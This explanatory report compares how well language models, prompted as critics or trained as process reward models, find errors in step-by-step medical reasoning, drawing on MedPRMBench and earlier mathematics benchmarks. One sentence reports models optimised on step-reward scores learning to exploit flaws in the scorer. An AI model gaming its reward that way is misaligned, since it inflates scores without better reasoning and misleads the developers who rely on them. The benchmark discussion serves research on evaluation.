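# How well language models find errors in step-by-step medical reasoning

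## What checking medical reasoning step by step involves

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers a medical question, and a second model can then mark each step as sound or wrong. A model that is prompted to do this, with no extra training for it, is called a critic. Researchers test critics on reasoning with known errors. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large medical test set of this kind, includes an example that shows why checking each step is worthwhile.

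The correct diagnosis in the example is immature teratoma, a tumour that contains embryonic tissue. Step 5 of the reasoning cites a result for AFP (alpha-fetoprotein, a protein that doctors measure in the blood when they suspect certain tumours), but the question gives no AFP result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the made-up result. The reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, so a grader who checks only the final answer gives it full marks.

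This particular error is a planted one: the test's builders altered a correct piece of reasoning to include it. But models also reach right answers through wrong steps with nobody's help. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read model-written mathematics solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of them for grade-school problems and in 51.8% for the hardest competition set. The medical evidence is thinner. When physicians reviewed the model-written reasoning behind MedPRMBench, all of which had ended on the right answer, they faulted 5.3% of it. (They faulted the expert-written reasoning more often, at 17.7%, so these figures partly reflect how strict the reviewers were.)

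### Outcome checking and step checking

A reasoning chain is a numbered series of steps that leads from a question to an answer. Each step is usually a single inference, or a finding and what follows from it. The altered chains in MedPRMBench average 9.6 steps.

Outcome checking compares only the final answer with a known right answer. Step checking judges every step of the reasoning, so for a question $Q$ and a chain of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it gives $n$ correct-or-incorrect verdicts where outcome checking gives one. The difference matters most when the final answer is correct, because outcome checking then misses any errors in the steps.

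The two tools for step checking are critics and process reward models (PRMs). A PRM is trained to give every reasoning step a correctness score, typically a probability, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole chain. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPRM* that a conventional PRM judges step $i$ from the question and the steps up to $i$. A critic usually has the entire chain in its prompt. It can also explain its verdict in writing, which helps a doctor decide whether to believe it.

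A PRM needs step labels to learn from, and human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, an influential automatic method, gets around this with a rule that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out formally. Take the chain up to step $s_k$, have a model complete it $M$ times, and compare each completion's answer with the known answer $y^*$:

$$\hat r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one completion from } s_k \text{ reaches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

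The rule is easy to apply, but the teratoma chain shows its flaw. The step with the invented AFP result can still lead to the right diagnosis, as it does in the chain itself, so the step gets the label "correct" if sampling finds any such continuation. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that PRMs of this sort measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. A step checker trained this way can therefore inherit the weakness of outcome checking from its labels.

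### What critics are for

The simplest use of a step checker is to screen solutions for flawed reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran a trained step checker on a public collection of model-written solutions whose final answers had all passed a check, and estimated that 7.0% had flawed reasoning. Anyone training a model on such a collection can then remove the flawed solutions. In a clinic, a step checker could similarly flag a doubtful step for a doctor before anyone acts on the recommendation.

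Screening requires a critic with a low false-alarm rate per step, because chains are long. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of flawless ten-step chains ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). A doctor who sees that many false alarms will probably stop reading the critic's warnings.

Developers can also use step verdicts to train a model, rewarding it for each sound step rather than only for a correct final answer. This is appealing in medicine because a reward based only on the answer also reinforces reasoning that contains errors such as the invented AFP result. However, *VeriGate* (2026) describes how models optimised directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the scorer, which raises the reward without improving the reasoning. Pandit and colleagues add that training with step rewards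 has so far brought only limited gains over training with outcome rewards.

The remaining use is choosing among candidate answers. A model writes several answers to the same question, a PRM scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this more effective than a majority vote, but the medical results mostly disagree. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on their own data and used it to pick from 64 candidate answers per question. They tested it on two sets of medical exam questions, with three different models writing the answers, and scored each reasoning chain by its worst step. Taking the top-scoring chain did worse than a plain majority vote in five of the six combinations. Using the scores to weight the votes helped in all six, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points, and only the largest gain remained statistically significant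 after correction for the number of comparisons. A PRM that is good at finding errors in steps may therefore still be poor at selecting whole answers.

### The tests that came from mathematics

Step-level supervision first became established in mathematics, where problems have definite answers and a competent reader can verify each line. In the standard reference, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people judge each step of model-written solutions and trained a verifier to predict those judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over supervision by final answers at about 8%. In a smaller controlled experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained reward models on identical solutions, changing only the kind of supervision. Step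 labels produced better reward models than final-answer labels at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They cautioned that flawed solutions with right answers may be unusually common in the problem set they used, which would make checking by final answer look worse than it is elsewhere.

For a while, researchers mostly judged PRMs by how much they helped in picking answers. ProcessBench replaced this with a direct test on 3,400 solutions, which twelve open models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The critic must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked only for the earliest error because whether the steps that build on it are "correct" is a matter of convention. For example, step 3 might conclude that $x = 2$ when the truth is $x = 3$, and step 4 might then do flawless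 algebra with $x = 2$. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level training labelled each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed.

General-purpose models outscored the specialised models that had been expected to do best. On an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, only prompted as a critic, scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best previously released process reward model (PRM) scored 42.1.

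PRMBench, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, differs in two ways that carried over into medicine. The critic must judge every step, and the errors come sorted by type. Song and colleagues took correct solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite them so that they contained specified faults, which gave 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The nine types fall into three groups:

- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
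- **Soundness** covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply, and falsehoods stated with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity** covers missing prerequisites, statements subtly altered to look right, and a control type in which the chain is a correct alternative solution and the critic should leave it alone.

In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini shared the top model score on PRMBench, 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a 394-problem subset. Human volunteers scored 83.8. The scale is PRMScore, which gives equal weight to finding wrong steps and recognising sound ones. Song and colleagues also compared PRMScore with success at picking the best of eight answers, and found essentially no relation across seven PRMs. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but picked answers slightly better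 than the PRM with the highest, 65.5.

That fifteen-point gap between models and people is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues report 74.6 on PRMBench for a trained model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Their table also lists the Gemini model at 70.3, while Song and colleagues list it at 68.8, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little. Scores for the stronger general models are missing. For instance, the comparison table in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) has no PRMBench entry for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

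ProcessBench has become outdated faster. Wu and colleagues found that most long-reasoning models now score above 90 at detecting that a solution contains an error, though the best open models they tried still score only around 80 at identifying the exact step. They attribute the high scores to the age of the solutions, which come from models that did not reason at length before answering and that make more elementary mistakes.

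Newer tests therefore use harder material. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. As a critic, GPT-5 reached 86.5% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sound steps and on wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The weaker checkers failed by marking nearly every step as correct, which does little harm on easy material but would be dangerous in a medical critic.

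### What medicine adds

Tests designed for mathematical reasoning apply only partly to medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues kept PRMBench's three groups of error types but needed 14 types instead of nine, and they report that PRMs trained on mathematics miss most clinical errors. Several features of clinical reasoning help explain why.

Medical reasoning depends on facts that cannot be derived. A reader can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but a patient's creatinine level, a blood measure of kidney function, has to come from a blood test. MedPRMBench gives an example of a reasoning chain which states that creatinine is normal and that contrast dye for a scan is therefore safe, when the case never mentions creatinine. The inference from normal creatinine to safe dye is reasonable, so the error can be found only by comparing the chain with the case notes. General medical knowledge can't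 be derived from the case either. For example, the time limit of 4.5 hours for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke does not follow from anything in the patient's history, so a critic must already know it or be able to look it up.

Checking a step also requires taking the patient's details into account. A chain may state the standard adult dose of a drug correctly, but applying it to a small child is dangerous. A fact check of the statement alone would miss this error because it depends on the patient's age, which may appear only once, in the first line of a long description. Questions in MedPRMBench average 917 characters, compared with 153 in PRMBench, so the critic has much more information to process.

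A critic also has to catch omissions, which can matter more than false statements. For example, a chain might recommend a CT scan with contrast dye without mentioning kidney function. Every sentence in it may be true, so the critic has to notice the missing check and assign the error to a step, presumably the one that goes ahead without it. Proofs have gaps too, and PRMBench has an error type for them, but a reader can fill in a missing line of algebra afterwards, while a kidney test done after the dye is injected is too late to prevent harm.

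Finally, medicine often allows several acceptable courses of action. For some early-stage cancers, guidelines support both surgery and stereotactic body radiation therapy (a short course of tightly focused, high-dose radiation) as first treatments. A critic that treats either one as the only right choice will flag sound steps in chains that recommend the other. It should instead flag steps that dismiss a reasonable alternative. Different routes through a mathematics problem normally lead to the same answer, but sound medical reasoning can lead to different treatments, so an answer key that lists only one will mark an error-free chain wrong if it recommends another.

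## How medical, reasoning and frontier models compare

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models as critics on MedPRMBench. Five are small open medical models, which their developers trained further on medical material. Six are open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other nine are frontier models from early 2026 or earlier, which the team accessed through company interfaces.

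The groups overlap somewhat. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model but is grouped with the frontier models, as are two other DeepSeek models whose weights anyone can download. Most general-purpose models are in the frontier group, so there is no separate group of open general models to compare with the medical ones. The closest match is Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), which is grouped with the reasoning models but can also answer without thinking first.

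The main score is PRMScore, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising sound steps. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the steps in question and is usually right about the ones it picks out. The frontier models average a PRMScore of 70.4, compared with 54.8 for the medical models and 53.8 for the open reasoning models. Flagging steps at random would score 50 at best, so the typical open critic is only slightly better than guessing.

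MedPRMBench has two chains for each question: a clean chain, which its builders accepted as correct, and a corrupted chain, a version of it into which language models put errors. The table gives the results on corrupted chains. Error recall is the share of wrong steps that a critic flags, and correct-step acceptance is the share of sound steps that it marks as sound. Discrimination is error recall plus correct-step acceptance, minus 100. It is 0 for a critic whose flags are unrelated to the errors and 100 for a perfect one. Zheng and colleagues list correct-step acceptance for only nine of the critics. The other values, marked ≈, follow from PRMScore and error recall, given that about 37% of the steps in corrupted chains are wrong. UltraMedical-8B and Meerkat-8B share a row, which shows their mean, inferred from the group average.

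| Critic | PRMScore | Error recall (%) | Correct-step acceptance (%) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open medical models (average)** | **54.8** | **35.3** | **≈77** | **≈12** |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 57.9 | 39.9 | 75.8 | 16 |
| TxGemma-9B | 57.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 | 15 |
| UltraMedical-8B and Meerkat-8B | ≈55.8 | ≈41 | ≈71 | ≈12 |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 | 6 |
| **Open reasoning models (average)** | **53.8** | **59.3** | **≈56** | **≈15** |
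| Sky-T1-32B | 65.4 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 59.3 | 39.4 | ≈79 | ≈18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 60.4 | ≈57 | ≈17 |
| Marco-o1 | 54.3 | 24.3 | ≈87 | ≈12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47.4 | 75.0 | 31.4 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 | 2 |
| **Frontier models (average)** | **70.4** | **71.1** | **≈72** | **≈43** |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6 | 76.9 | ≈74 | ≈51 |
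| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 | 52 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.4 | 76.0 | ≈71 | ≈47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 | ≈74 | ≈43 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.4 | 70.4 | ≈72 | ≈42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.4 | 81.0 | ≈56 | ≈37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 41.5 | ≈85 | ≈27 |

The medical models' one-point lead over the open reasoning models means little. The order reverses on discrimination, where both groups do poorly. Scores also vary widely within the groups, especially among the reasoning models, where 26 points separate Sky-T1-32B from QwQ-32B. Sky-T1-32B ties with DeepSeek-V3.2 and beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it comes from NovaSky, a team that advertised a recipe for training a reasoning model for under $450.

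Gemini flags only 41.5% of wrong steps, but it catches the first wrong step in 67.8% of chains. For GPT-5.4 the two figures are much closer, at 79.0% and 83.0%. Gemini may tend to flag the step where the reasoning goes wrong and then pass later steps that build on it. Under ProcessBench's rule, which counts only the earliest error, Gemini would score better, though still well behind GPT-5.4.

A newer model isn't always a better critic. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores five points below its predecessor, V3.1. It catches more errors (81% versus 69%) but accepts fewer sound steps (about 56% versus about 74%).

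### Missed errors and false alarms

The average corrupted chain has about nine steps, of which three or four are wrong. On such a chain, QwQ-32B would catch about three of the errors but also flag about five of the six correct steps. A doctor would learn almost nothing from these flags because nearly every step would have one.

Meditron3-8B has the opposite problem. It would flag roughly one step in every two chains and miss 90% of the errors. This is arguably more dangerous than over-flagging, since a doctor soon learns to ignore a critic that objects to everything but may take a page of approved steps for a second opinion. (The critics' prompt includes a worked example that marks every step as sound, and a weak model may simply be copying it.)

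GPT-5.4 would catch between two and three of the errors and raise one or two false alarms, so about two in three of its flags would be right. That ratio depends on more than a third of the test's steps being wrong. If only 5% of steps were wrong and GPT-5.4 kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one flag in seven would be right. If its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 95% of flawless ten-step chains. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rate comes from sound steps in corrupted chains, and a critic may behave differently when the whole chain is sound. But even the best critic in the table probably raises too many false alarms to run unattended over mostly sound reasoning.

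Claude Opus 4.5 tells wrong steps from sound ones about as well as GPT-5.4. It catches 82.5% of wrong steps, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.4, but it also flags 31% of sound steps, compared with 26%. For someone choosing between the two, the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms matters more than the 1.7-point difference in PRMScore.

Over-flagging can also produce a misleadingly good score if the metric measures only how well a model finds errors. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) point out that a model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the notes contain an error. They tested 15 open models on whole clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. On the English set drawn from MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes with planted errors, the three models with the highest F1 were the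 three worst at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

PRMScore largely avoids this problem because it includes a second F1 for recognising sound steps. For example, on chains with at least one error of medical fact or evidence, which make up most of MedPRMBench, QwQ-32B's F1 for finding wrong steps is 55.8, higher than that of any open medical model. But its F1 for sound steps is only 24.4, which lowers its PRMScore on those chains to 40.1.

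A model that flags too many notes may still have some use as a first filter. Zhang and Beheshti tested models on pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. They showed each model one note at a time and asked it to quote the text it considered wrong. In the MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both notes, its quotation from the faulty note overlapped the actual error 69% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of these pairs, on average, the model also quoted the corresponding correct sentence from the sound note.

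So these models often find the relevant sentence but can't tell whether it is wrong. Zhang and Beheshti suggest that models that flag too much could screen notes if a clinician reviews every flag and errors are common enough to make the false alarms tolerable. In much ordinary clinical work, errors are too rare for this.

### What might explain the gap

Medical training gives no clear advantage on MedPRMBench among models of around 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, which has no medical specialisation, scores 57.5. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which its developers trained for complex medical reasoning, scores 57.9, and the other medical models score lower.

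This comparison is not controlled, though. At least three of the medical models build on Meta's Llama, not on Qwen, and the critics include no unmodified Llama model. A medical model could therefore be much better than the model it started from and still only match Qwen3-8B.

Zhang and Beheshti come closer to a fair test by comparing five pairs of models, each made up of a general and a medical model from the same family and of similar size. Their main measure is the share of note pairs on which the model gets both notes right. The table shows that share alongside discrimination, calculated from their figures for faulty notes flagged and sound notes passed.

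| General model → medical model | Both notes right (%) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B → MedGemma 27B | 10.2 → 23.1 | 6.2 → 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B → UltraMedical 70B | 20.0 → 25.7 | 15.0 → 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B → UltraMedical 8B | 14.6 → 20.0 | 5.4 → 8.4 |
| Gemma 3-4B → MedGemma 4B | 4.6 → 15.0 | 1.4 → 5.1 |
| Phi-4-mini → MediPhi 4B | 12.7 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 2.8 |

The medical version of a model does better than the general version in four of five comparisons. Much of the gain comes from fewer false alarms: Gemma 3-27B passes 21% of sound notes, while MedGemma 27B passes 56%. MedGemma catches fewer errors (61% against 85%), but its discrimination is still 11 points higher. The best of all 15 models on the pairs was a general model, Qwen 3-32B, at 28.0%.

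Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note. They usually failed by giving two nearly identical notes the same verdict, and so getting only one right. This is not quite worse than guessing, because a coin would also get both notes wrong in 25% of pairs, whereas Qwen 3-32B's average rates imply that it did so in only about 7%.

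The two studies suggest that medical training makes a given model somewhat better at checking, but not enough to make up for starting with a weaker model. The frontier advantage also appears in Zhang and Beheshti's data. GPT-5 mini, the one proprietary model they ran on the MEDEC set, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. They acknowledge that one model on one test set is limited evidence, but the result agrees with MedPRMBench.

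Size doesn't explain the ranking, though it presumably helps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the largest open critic on MedPRMBench, scores 59.3, less than two points above Qwen3-8B and six below Sky-T1-32B. The three critics with 32 billion parameters score 65.4, 47.4 and 39.0. Zhang and Beheshti also found uneven gains from size. Within the Qwen 3 family, the share of pairs in which the model got both notes right fell from 17.0% at 4 billion parameters to 12.1% at 8 billion, then rose to 28.0% at 32 billion.

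Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee a good critic either. Here DeepSeek-R1 scores below DeepSeek-V3.1, a more general model from the same company. This is surprising because in mathematics, the reasoning model o1-mini scored far above GPT-4o on ProcessBench. The two "distilled" critics, which were trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output, discriminate much less well than DeepSeek-R1 does (18 and 6, against 36). They may have learned the style of its reasoning without the knowledge needed to check a medical claim.

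The ability to answer medical questions is also a poor guide to how well a model finds errors. QwQ-32B gets 81% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but is the worst of the 20 models at finding errors. Sky-T1-32B gets only 70% and is the best open model at it. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the right option. To check someone else's reasoning, it has to judge each claim, including those that have little effect on the answer.

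Some of the exam results are hard to believe, however. GPT-5.2, the second-best critic, gets 60.7% on MedQA, below the 69.5% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller and older model. The test format is probably the cause, because models were told to output only the letter of the answer. GPT-5.2's F1 score on the same questions, averaged over the four letters, is 72.5, well above its accuracy. This is roughly the score expected if a third of its replies contained no usable letter and about 90% of the rest were right. GLM-4.7 shows the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues warn that the format disadvantages models tuned to explain their answers.

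The figures for QwQ-32B and Sky-T1-32B show no such mismatch, so the contrast between those two probably holds, although the comparison is still indirect. MedPRMBench kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong at least half the time, and more than half of its test questions come from published case reports rather than exams. A critic's accuracy on those questions would better predict how well it checks the reasoning about them.

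### How much the test itself contributes

Part of the gap between open and frontier critics may come from how Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison. Six of the 11 open critics, including QwQ-32B and both distilled models, had to answer in a fixed format with exactly one label per step. The team acknowledges that this differs from letting a model write a free-form critique. If the format cut short the thinking that reasoning models depend on, QwQ-32B's score of 39.0 reflects the format as well as the model's ability.

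The format used to collect a model's verdicts probably affects its scores. As a critic on MedPRMBench, Qwen3-8B is fairly balanced, flagging 60% of wrong steps and accepting about 57% of sound ones. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same model on PRMBench's mathematics, they took its verdict from the probabilities it gave to a plus and a minus sign. It then flagged 97.5% of wrong steps and accepted only 10% of sound ones. The subject matter also differs, so the format may not explain the whole change, but mathematics alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

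Zhang and Beheshti saw similar swings without changing the test material. They tried a neutral prompt and a cautious one that told the model to prefer "no error" when in doubt, each with two sampling methods. On one English test set, Llama 3.1-70B got both notes right in 9.0% to 45.2% of pairs, depending on the prompt and sampling method. Seven of the 15 models went from over-flagging with the neutral prompt to under-flagging with the cautious one on at least one test set. Flagging rates also varied by language, with Qwen 3-8B flagging 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

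A critic's balance between missed errors and false alarms can therefore vary, so a hospital that adopted one would have to measure that balance with its own prompt and in its own language. The weaker models did poorly under either prompt, with at least 13 of the 15 models scoring below 25%, the level expected from coin tosses.

The frontier models may also have had an advantage because they helped make the test. Physicians corrected the test's reasoning and error labels, and two panels of three language models each voted on whether to adopt the corrections. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each sat on at least one panel. The team dropped a question when a panel rejected the correction, which removed 1,600 of 14,981 completed annotations. The final data therefore excludes some cases in which these models disagreed with a physician. This effect is probably too small to explain the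 gap, since Gemini came last in its group despite voting on both panels, and GLM-4.7 scored 72.4 without voting on either.

### The repeated-sampling check

The differences within the top group are much less certain than the gap between the groups. Zheng and colleagues retested four frontier critics on 800 questions, about 57 for each error type, to measure how much a critic's score varies from run to run. This time, each critic rated every step five times, using a numerical validity score instead of the plus or minus sign that it wrote for each step in the main test.

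| Critic | Main test | 800-question check (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.4 | 80.5 |

Chance variation between runs turned out to be small. Five runs of the same model never differed by more than 0.39 points, and combining the five answers changed a model's score by at most 0.87. But the ranking changed. GLM-4.7 went from last of the four to level with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 fell from second to last, and the distance between best and worst shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4. (GLM-4.7's result is a little less reliable than the others, because 5 to 7% of its responses were missing in each run, after timeouts on long prompts.)

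The two columns may not measure the same thing, so the difference of five to eight points may not show that numerical scores make these models better critics. The main test uses corrupted chains only. The check covered 1,600 combinations of question and chain, or two chains for each of the 800 questions, so the critics evidently read the clean chains too. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the reported scores include the clean chains.

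Including clean chains could raise or lower a model's score. If GPT-5.4 kept its error recall of 79.0% and accepted 74.3% of sound steps in every chain, adding the clean chains would lower its PRMScore from 75.4 to about 69, because the extra sound steps would bring many more false alarms. If it instead accepted 95% of the steps in clean chains and handled the corrupted chains as before, its PRMScore would rise to about 79. The mix of questions also differs, since the check gives rare error types much more weight.

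The comparison among the four models is safer because they all faced the same conditions within each test. On that evidence, a lead of one to three points between frontier critics in the main ranking is too unreliable to base a choice on. Results on a harder selection of 700 MedPRMBench chains support this, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept their order but finished within 0.8 points of one another.

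### Later models

All of these critics are now old for this field. R&D World reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near zero at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for its later model GPT-6 Astra. Progress on games can't be converted into a PRMScore, but some of it probably carries over to checking an argument.

A search for step-level medical results on later models found none. It covered GPT-6 Astra by name but not Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so results for those may exist. The 75.4 for GPT-5.4 is best read as the level reached by prompted critics by early 2026, and current models may well do better.

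## Which kinds of error critics miss

Zheng and colleagues score critics on each of MedPRMBench's 14 error types using an error-type slice, the set of all corrupted chains with at least one error of that type. They count every step in those chains.

Scores vary more by kind of error for frontier critics than for open ones. Frontier critics average a PRMScore of 64.5 on chains with redundant steps and 74.6 on chains that dismiss a valid alternative. For both groups of open critics, scores on the hardest and easiest kinds of error differ by less than three points.

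The table gives each group's average PRMScore and splits the frontier result into its two parts. (A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Reasoning narrows it wrongly by dropping a serious candidate too early.)

| Error in the chain | Open medical | Open reasoning | Frontier | Frontier error recall (%) | Frontier correct-step acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
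| **All corrupted chains** | **54.8** | **53.8** | **70.4** | **71.1** | **≈72** |
| Redundant step | 54.2 | 51.9 | 64.5 | 56.2 | 73.5 |
| Distracting information | 53.3 | 52.1 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| Narrowed differential diagnosis | 54.3 | 52.8 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 67.8 |
| Invented information | 54.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 54.3 | 54.4 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| Wrong medical fact or evidence | 54.4 | 54.4 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 70.9 |
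| Confident claim that contradicts the case | 55.6 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 67.7 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.8 | 54.5 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Wrong timing or sequence | 55.6 | 54.5 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Missed prerequisite | 55.5 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| Knowledge that does not fit the patient | 55.1 | 53.9 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Wrong number | 55.9 | 54.3 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
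| Missed safety check | 55.2 | 54.4 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| Valid alternative dismissed | 56.0 | 54.2 | 74.6 | 78.8 | 76.5 |

Open reasoning critics do worst on the same three error types as frontier critics: redundant steps, distracting information and narrowed differentials. Open medical critics do worst on distracting information, followed by redundant steps and invented information. But the open critics' scores are close together and near what random flagging would achieve, so the order of the error types means little.

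The PRMScore alone doesn't show why a slice is hard. For example, all three groups flag more steps when a chain contains a confident claim that contradicts the case. Open reasoning critics catch 69.5% of wrong steps on these chains, up from 59.3% overall, but accept only 47.3% of sound steps, down from about 56%. Words like "definitively" seem to make these critics more likely to reject steps throughout the chain, which hardly improves their ability to tell which steps are wrong.

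The easiest type of error to catch may be easy partly because the errors were inserted clumsily. In the published example of a dismissed alternative, one sentence calls film badges the best way to measure radiation exposure and then calls a different method the only acceptable one. A critic can spot that contradiction without medical knowledge.

Comparing error types within one group of critics is safer than comparing groups on one error type, because the two groups' runs may have used different versions of the labels. Zheng and colleagues state that all models faced the same test population, but the detailed results imply that, on chains with invented information, 39% of steps are wrong in the frontier critics' runs and 45% in those of the six open critics that answered in a fixed format.

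### What a slice score mixes together

A low score on a slice named for one kind of error doesn't prove that critics miss that kind of error. In one printed example, a woman develops jaundice and fever two months after surgery on a liver cyst. The corrupted reasoning has six steps, and three are wrong. Steps 3 and 4 suggest tests she doesn't need. Step 6 rules out a cancer on the grounds that two months is too short for the cyst to have turned malignant.

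This chain has two redundant steps and a timing error at step 6, so it belongs in the slices for both kinds of error. A critic that flags only step 6 catches the timing error and misses both redundant steps, but its error recall on the chain is 33% in both slices.

Most corrupted chains contain more than one type of error, with an average of 3.25 types per chain in the test set. Many wrong steps also have more than one error label. In the training data, only 9 of the 1,487 chains with a contradiction between steps have no other type of error.

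Type-specific recall avoids the mixing by counting only steps with the label in question. Zheng and colleagues report it for their own PRM, which they trained from Qwen3-8B. The table compares that recall with the same model's slice results.

| Error type | Steps with this label | PRMScore on slice | Error recall on slice (%) | Type-specific recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed prerequisite | 1,124 | 84.1 | 68.2 | 53.4 |
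| Wrong medical fact or evidence | 7,248 | 85.2 | 73.2 | 67.2 |
| Missed safety check | 1,900 | 85.1 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 1,764 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Wrong timing or sequence | 1,882 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Knowledge that does not fit the patient | 1,264 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 81.0 |
| Narrowed differential diagnosis | 2,135 | 86.2 | 74.7 | 84.9 |
| Confident claim that contradicts the case | 1,411 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 86.3 |
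| Invented information | 3,888 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 86.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 1,044 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Redundant step | 2,880 | 87.5 | 78.7 | 94.6 |
| Distracting information | 1,034 | 87.5 | 79.9 | 95.5 |
| Valid alternative dismissed | 691 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 96.8 |
| Wrong number | 904 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 97.5 |

The model misses nearly half of the steps that skip a prerequisite but only one in forty of those with a wrong number. This gap is not apparent from the slice scores, which range only from 84.1 to 89.3.

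The slices put the error types in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between slice scores and type-specific recall. For this model, they distort the size of the differences between types much more than the order of difficulty. This may not hold for prompted critics, which raise many more false alarms.

How the builders planted the errors may explain part of the pattern. The two types they created by removing something, missed prerequisites and missed safety checks, are among the hardest to catch. Redundant steps and distractors, which they created by adding something, are among the easiest. Wrong medical facts are probably hard for a different reason, since a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't contain enough medical knowledge to catch them all.

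### Redundant steps

All nine frontier critics catch a smaller share of errors on chains with redundant steps than they do overall. Their average error recall falls from 71.1% to 56.2%, and GPT-5.4's falls from 79.0% to 60.3%. They accept sound steps about as often as usual, so missed errors account for their lower scores on these chains.

Zheng and colleagues gave the models that planted these errors an example about appendicitis, and it suggests a reason. In it, a 25-year-old man has pain in the lower right abdomen, tenderness, fever and a raised white blood cell count. The original reasoning concludes that he probably has appendicitis and should see a surgeon. The corrupted version adds an abdominal MRI scan and a barium enema, an X-ray of the bowel taken after a doctor fills it with a contrast liquid. The justification given for the enema is that it could help show the anatomy of the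 caecum, the part of the bowel next to the appendix.

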